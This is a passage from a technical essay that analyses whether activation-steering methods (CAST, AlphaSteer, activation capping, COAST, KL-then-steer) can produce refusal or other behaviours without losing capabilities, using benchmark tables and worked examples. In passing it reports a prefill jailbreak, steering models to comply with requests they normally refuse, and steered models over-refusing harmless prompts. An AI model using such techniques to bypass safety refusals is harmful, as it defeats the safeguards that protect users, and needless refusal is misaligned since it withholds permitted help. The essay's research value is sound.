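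One way to look for shared components would be to find a circuit for arithmetic with the same method and count the connections it shares with the refusal circuit. If each circuit contained a random 10% of the model's connections, about 10% of either circuit would also belong to the other. A much larger overlap would suggest shared components, but the two tasks might still use them in different ways.

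A more direct test would repeat the refusal experiment on GSM8K, measuring accuracy while steering the model and holding every connection outside the refusal circuit at its unsteered value. If accuracy fell as much as under ordinary steering, steering's effect on the refusal circuit would be enough to explain the capability loss too. If accuracy recovered while the model still refused, the loss must have depended on the other 90% of the connections.

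Even if the circuit accounted for all of the capability loss, the vector might contain separable parts, as it did in the attention heads that SKOP corrected. The experiment would therefore need a second stage that splits the vector within the circuit and measures how each part affects refusal and arithmetic.

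## Can the capability loss be removed while the behavior stays?

When Luo and colleagues corrected their vectors with SKOP, most of the capability loss disappeared, even though the model was still steered on the benchmark questions. Few other attempts to reduce side effects leave steering on during the benchmark.

Researchers have tried to preserve capabilities by steering less often, limiting the strength of the steering, choosing a less disruptive intervention, and retraining the model. Each attempt can also test for entanglement, because if a behavior and a capability need the same directions, no method should be able to produce the behavior without harming the capability. This test works only if the method changes the activations while the model is using the capability.

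### Steering only when a gate opens

Conditional steering adds the vector only to inputs that pass a test. An early version, CAST, comes from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). It uses a behavior vector v, which produces refusal, and a condition vector c, which represents the kind of prompt that should trigger it:

h' = h + g·a·v, where g = 1 if the cosine between the prompt's activation and c exceeds a threshold, and g = 0 otherwise

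CAST runs this test only while the model reads the prompt, according to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on selective refusal that uses CAST as a baseline. If the prompt meets the test's condition, CAST steers every token the model then generates. *C-ΔΘ* chose the layer and threshold that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a well-tuned test should leave the answer to an algebra question unsteered.

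Suppose the gate opens on a share f of a benchmark's questions, and that steering all of them would cost L points. If the questions are about equally vulnerable, the measured loss is

f · L

If steering lowers the algebra score by L = 20 points when the gate is open, and the gate opens on a fraction f = 0.01 of the questions, the measured loss is 0.2 points, too small to notice. If f = 0, the measured loss is zero whether L is 0 or 60. We can then conclude from an unchanged score only that the gate stayed closed, not whether refusal and algebra rely on the same mechanisms.

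In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward harmlessness, which lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 4.67 out of 10 at the strongest setting. They then steered only the prompts that a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged as unsafe. It classified every MT-Bench request as safe, so the model answered all of them without steering. This guaranteed that the loss would disappear, but the vector would still lower the score by 1.86 points wherever it was active.

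A gate that needed less compute and used the model's own activations classified 80% of the MT-Bench requests as safe. If the loss were the same on every request, steering the other 20% would lower the score by about 0.37 points.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the yes-or-no decision with a gate that takes any value between 0 and 1. Each steered layer has its own gate, which sets the strength separately for every token. For a method that adds a vector, this comes to

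h' = h + g(h)·a·v

The gate g is trained to distinguish texts that show the unwanted behavior, such as toxic ones, from neutral texts. It is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic, so g is trained on the average activation of each text and then applied to individual tokens.

This gate never closes completely, so a little of the vector reaches neutral text too, but probably still too little for a useful test. If g were 0.05 throughout a benchmark, a 20-point loss at full strength would shrink to 1 point if losses grow linearly with strength, and to 0.05 points if they grow quadratically.

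Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that their method reduces toxicity more than CAST does and preserves performance better. This result is useful for deploying steering, and it suggests that the gate recognizes toxic text well. Learning about entanglement would also require the average gate value on the benchmark and the benchmark score with the gate held at 1.

MMLU questions are also easy cases for a gate, because they look nothing like the prompts that should open it. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases in *PatchBench*. They collected harmful requests that models had answered and generated 29 related prompts for each. Nineteen were variants with the same harmful intent, such as paraphrases and translations. The other ten were harmless prompts that shared the original's structure or some of its alarming words.

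They tested CAST and three other methods, one of which steers every prompt. MMLU scores could stay almost unchanged while the steered model wrongly refused many harmless prompts similar to those it was meant to refuse. These refusals aren't capability losses, because they are the target behavior occurring on the wrong prompts. But such prompts could be a better test of capability, because the vector is more likely to be active on them. The test could check whether the answers the model does give are still correct.

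### A push that is zero on ordinary text

*AlphaSteer* (2025), another of the methods that Canesse and colleagues tested, has no separate gate. It computes the push from the activation itself:

h' = h + Δh

Here Δ is a trained matrix (not a change in h). Training makes Δh close to a refusal direction r for malicious prompts and close to zero for benign ones. The inputs that a matrix maps to zero form its null space, so the method is called null-space steering.

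An unchanged benchmark score is weak evidence that refusal and a capability have separate representations. Suppose benign activations have the form (x, 0), malicious ones have the form (x, 1), and the capability reads the first entry. Let the refusal direction r be (1, 0), the same direction the capability uses. If steering adds the output of a matrix that maps (x, y) to (y, 0), it adds r to malicious activations and nothing to benign ones. A benchmark of benign text then shows no capability loss at any steering strength, even though refusal and the capability are completely entangled.

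*AlphaSteer* reports that benign activations stay largely unchanged even as the steering strength increases. The training constraint produces this result, at least for text similar to the benign prompts used to build the matrix, so it is less surprising than it would be with an ordinary vector. Adding r itself to the activations on benchmark questions would show how the refusal direction affects the capability.

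### Capping one direction

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) limited activations along a direction instead of shifting them by a fixed amount. They had models answer questions as 275 characters, such as a pirate or a ghost, and in their default role as a helpful assistant. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation for the default role minus the mean activation across the characters. In some conversations, especially emotional or philosophical ones, models drift toward the character end of the axis and become more likely to give harmful answers.

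Their method, activation capping, keeps the model from drifting too far:

h' = h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The inner product ⟨h, v⟩ is the token's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 10, a token at 12 stays where it is, a token at 9.5 moves up by 0.5, and a token at 4 moves up by 6. So the method checks every token but changes only those below τ.

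Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful responses to prompts that assign the model a harmful persona fell by nearly 60%, and scores did not drop on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8K (math) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected capping might weaken "soft skills".

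This result looks somewhat better than it is, because the researchers used the same four benchmarks both to choose the setting and to argue that capping preserves capabilities. They tried several cap levels, layer ranges and depths, looking for the best tradeoff between fewer harmful responses and the summed change on those benchmarks. Summing the changes can also hide a loss, because a 3% gain on IFEval would cancel a 3% drop on GSM8K.

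With some settings, scores on some benchmarks rose slightly. Chance could explain this, since EQ-Bench has only 171 problems and the best of many settings will tend to look good. Small differences in the setup can also change scores. When Lu and colleagues switched to faster software for another experiment, the switch alone lowered scores by 2% to 3%.

The gains could also be real. If the default role helps a model follow instructions, holding the model in that role should raise its score. Replacing min with max in the formula could test this, because it turns the lower limit into an upper one and would keep the model away from the assistant end. If that lowered the same scores more than equally large changes along other directions did, it would be evidence of a specific link between the axis and those abilities.

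How much we can infer about entanglement from the unchanged scores depends on how often the cap acted on benchmark text. The chosen cap was the 25th percentile of positions in a pool of default-role and character responses, which is roughly the average position of a default response. If benchmark answers had positions similar to those of default responses, roughly half would fall below the cap, and the test would be fairly demanding.

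But Lu and colleagues also found that coding questions, practical how-tos and other bounded tasks keep models near the assistant end. Most benchmark questions are bounded tasks, so the cap may have acted on far fewer tokens. The cap also applied to the questions themselves, but its level came from responses, so its effect there is harder to predict.

The main results give neither the share of benchmark tokens that the cap changed nor the average size of the change. Guessing is risky because honesty steering in Llama-3.3-70B pushed ordinary text that happened to lie on the wrong side of its boundary. If the cap changed 1% of benchmark tokens, the unchanged scores would be almost as uninformative as if it had changed none. If it changed half of them by as much as it changed tokens in harmful conversations, the scores would be good evidence that these abilities don't need positions below the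 cap.

### Choosing a less disruptive push

A method that reshapes the push can be more informative than one that withholds it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the steered activation that changes everything else as little as possible. They scale the original activation h to length 1, and require the new activation x to have length 1 and a chosen cosine with the target direction d. Many activations meet both requirements. Among them, their method, COAST, looks for the one with the smallest value of

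(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. It penalizes changes more heavily along directions in which ordinary activations are large.

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the target direction is the third axis and the required cosine is 0.6. The third entry must become 0.6, and because the length is fixed, at least one of the other two must shrink. Rotating h straight toward the target shrinks both in proportion, giving (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). If ordinary text uses the first axis much more heavily than the second, COAST should choose something close to (0.6, 0.53, 0.6), which preserves the first entry by shrinking the second further.

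Four models were steered toward complying with requests they would normally refuse. When steering was equally successful, accuracy on six small benchmarks was up to 20% higher than with ordinary vector addition. Plain rotation is a better comparison for testing the idea, because it also keeps the length fixed but ignores Σ. These values are percentages, averaged over all steering strengths.

| Model | Steering success, rotation | Steering success, COAST | Benchmark accuracy, rotation | Benchmark accuracy, COAST |
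| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |

Accuracy differs by at most 0.33 points, so the weighting by Σ adds almost nothing. One likely reason is that the search takes only a single step from the rotated activation. Rotation may also do so little damage that the weighting has little to prevent. Either way, most of the advantage over ordinary addition must come from something COAST and rotation share.

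Fixed length is one possible explanation. Another is that both methods scale the required cosine by how strongly a token already expresses the direction. If a token's cosine with d is 0.02, the new cosine must lie between −0.02 and 0.02, so it changes by at most 0.04. Ordinary addition shifts every token by the same amount. COAST and rotation therefore work partly like a soft gate. If benchmark text contains little of the direction, they barely steer on it, so their benchmark scores are weak evidence about entanglement, as with gating.

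Nguyen and colleagues also found that the quantity they minimize has a negative correlation with accuracy in Qwen2.5 14B, stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the points come from different steering strengths, and stronger steering both raises this quantity and lowers accuracy, so the length of the push alone might predict accuracy just as well. They did not compare the target direction with random directions.

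If a version of COAST clearly outperformed rotation while matching its push along d on every token, that would be evidence that much of the loss comes from avoidable changes in other directions. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the matrix reflects what is common in web text, and a direction that matters for arithmetic may be rare there and get little protection.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

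Stickland and colleagues changed the model instead of the vector. Their method, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes the model on ordinary requests while adding steering vectors of random strength, and penalizes

KL(steered model's predictions ‖ original model's predictions)

KL divergence measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. Minimizing it during fine-tuning teaches the model to answer ordinary requests as the original would, even with a steering vector added. The vectors used in training contrasted concepts such as crime or anger with harmless ones such as tennis.

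The table shows the results on MT-Bench and on an attack that starts the model's answer for it with a harmful opening.

| Steering strength | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, fine-tuned | Attack success, original | Attack success, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 | 92% | 90% |
| −0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 | 86% | 88% |
| −0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 74% | 74% |

Negative strengths steer toward harmlessness here. At −0.75, the attack succeeded equally often against both models. Steering lowered the original model's score by 1.86 points and the fine-tuned model's by 1.46, so fine-tuning removed about a fifth of the loss. At −0.5, fine-tuning removed more than half of the loss, but the attack succeeded slightly more often against the fine-tuned model.

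Some of the loss may be excess caution. Two system prompts that told the original model to be suspicious lowered its MT-Bench score to 3.54 and 4.44, because it refused too many harmless requests. A steered model that also refused harmless requests would score lower even if its abilities were unchanged.

We can't infer how the original model works from the fine-tuned model's tolerance of steering, because their weights differ. Suppose a capability in the original depends on 0.6x + 0.8y, so steering along x disturbs it. Fine-tuning could remove this overlap by making the capability depend on y alone, and steering along x would then do no harm. That would show that a model can have both the behavior and the capability without the overlap, but not that the original lacked it.

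Fine-tuning may also have taught the model to cancel the steering vector on ordinary requests but not on others. The vector would then be present during the benchmark but have little effect by the time the model picks its next word. This fits Stickland and colleagues' explanation that steering still works on adversarial prompts because they differ from the ordinary requests used in training.

Steering against a different behavior gives better evidence about the kind of damage that training prevented. Stickland and colleagues steered the same fine-tuned model against sycophancy, using a vector made for a different purpose than those used in training. At a given steering strength, the fine-tuned model picked the user's suggested answer less often than the original model and scored higher on TruthfulQA and MT-Bench. If training had only removed links between capabilities and concepts like crime,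 it should not have helped with sycophancy. The transfer suggests that part of the original capability loss was generic damage, although the vectors might also share a component.

### A more informative experiment

Most of these methods could test for entanglement with only small changes. The weights should stay fixed, and the vector should be active on the capability questions. CAST would need its gate forced open, and capping would need its cap raised until it changes a known share of benchmark tokens.

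The original and modified vectors should also produce the same amount of the target behavior, preferably in the answers that test the capability. Power-seeking would be a better target behavior for this comparison than refusal, since a model that refuses a math problem can't solve it.

Finally, each vector needs its own comparison with random directions of equal length, made from real activations and applied to the same tokens at the same layer. The quantity of interest is

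excess loss = loss from the vector − average loss from random directions of equal length

The table gives invented results for an original vector and two attempts to repair it.

| | Answers showing the behavior | Loss from the vector | Average loss from random directions | Excess loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original vector | 70% | 12 points | 3 points | 9 points |
| Repair A | 70% | 4 points | 3 points | 1 point |
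| Repair B | 70% | 11 points | 3 points | 8 points |

If repair A worked, most of the excess loss would have come from parts of the vector that the behavior doesn't need. A single failure like repair B would be only weak evidence that the behavior and the capability need the same machinery, because a better repair might exist. But if many different repairs all left an excess of about 8 points, shared machinery would become the likelier explanation.
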